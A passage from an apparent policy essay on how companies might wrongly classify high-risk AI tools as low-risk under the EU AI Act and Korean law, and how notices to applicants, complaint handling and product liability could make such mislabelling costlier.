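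The AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, and requires deployers to tell the people affected that they are using such a system. The explanation and the notice are required only if the system is classified as high-risk. If an integrator has wrongly classified its tool as low-risk, the deployer will see no need to tell applicants about it, and they won't learn that they have something to challenge.

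Kang raised the same problem about the Korean lender. An applicant who doesn't know that AI assessed the loan can hardly object to the result or ask for redress. South Korea gives people affected by any AI system the right to request an explanation where technically and reasonably possible, but companies must disclose their use of AI in advance only if the system is high-impact or generative.

A law could avoid this by requiring D to notify applicants whenever software processes their applications, whatever the software's risk class. The notice would name the product and link to its entry in the register. The link might read "registered as preparatory: does not rank applicants". An applicant who had seen a suitability score in a recruiter's email would then know to complain that the registration was wrong.

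Most rejected applicants would have no evidence that a hiring tool had treated them unfairly. If 200 people apply for one job, 199 will be rejected, and nearly all of them might have lost to a better candidate anyway, so one complaint is weak evidence against the tool. Fifty complaints about the same product from applicants to different employers would give an authority good reason to inspect it, provided that the complaints reached the authority and it recorded the product's name. In New York City, most of the test calls that auditors made about hiring tools never reached the department in charge.

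Notices cost D very little, but handling complaints could be expensive. Competitors might organise complaints against a rival, and a nervous employer might stop using even a harmless sorting tool to avoid complaints. The authority could limit this by treating complaints as a reason to examine the product, not as evidence against D. A dishonest employer could still hide the notice deep in its privacy policy, so the law would have to specify where it goes.

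### Liability for the harm

Every design so far is meant to make a wrong label more likely to be discovered. Liability instead gives a company a reason to prevent harm, regardless of the label or who chose it, because the company has to compensate the people harmed.

Liability adds a term to the threshold model, H, which is the extra compensation a company expects to pay if it skips the high-risk duties for a use that is high-risk. The threshold becomes s·C/(p·F + H). With the same costs as before and a 5% chance of detection, the threshold is 4 without liability and 0.5 if H is €350,000. The prospect of being sued can therefore lower the threshold as much as raising the chance of detection from 5% to 40%.

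Liability gives a company a reason to choose the "high" label only if the company would have to pay more compensation without the high-risk testing than with it. If the amount would be the same either way, liability might still give the company a reason to withdraw the product.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. A person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component, which could be M, can also be liable. So can a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, which could be D. None of them can exclude their liability to the injured person by contract.

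Suppose an integrator sells software that decides which emergency patients a hospital sees first, a use on the AI Act's high-risk list. The integrator labels it low-risk and skips the testing, and a patient dies because the software put them too far down the queue. Once the family has presented a plausible claim, they can ask a court to order the integrator to disclose relevant evidence. If the integrator refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the family shows that the integrator breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The integrator can dispute either presumption, but its failure to test would help the family's case as well as the authority's.

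For about a year, this second presumption will apply in fewer cases, because no one can breach the AI Act's duties for listed uses before they start in December 2027.

The directive gives much less protection to someone who loses a job interview. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of some data. Financial loss or discrimination alone doesn't give rise to a claim. For the ranking tool, H is therefore close to zero under the directive, and the threshold stays near 4.

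Rejected applicants have to rely mainly on discrimination law, which usually means suing the employer. That gives D a reason to ask for I's test results before buying, and for a contract term requiring I to pay if the results turn out to be false. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo similarly advises Korean companies to secure a contractual right to the developer's classification and the documents behind it. A bank with its own lawyers can insist on such a clause, but a firm that hires four people a year will probably have to accept I's standard terms.
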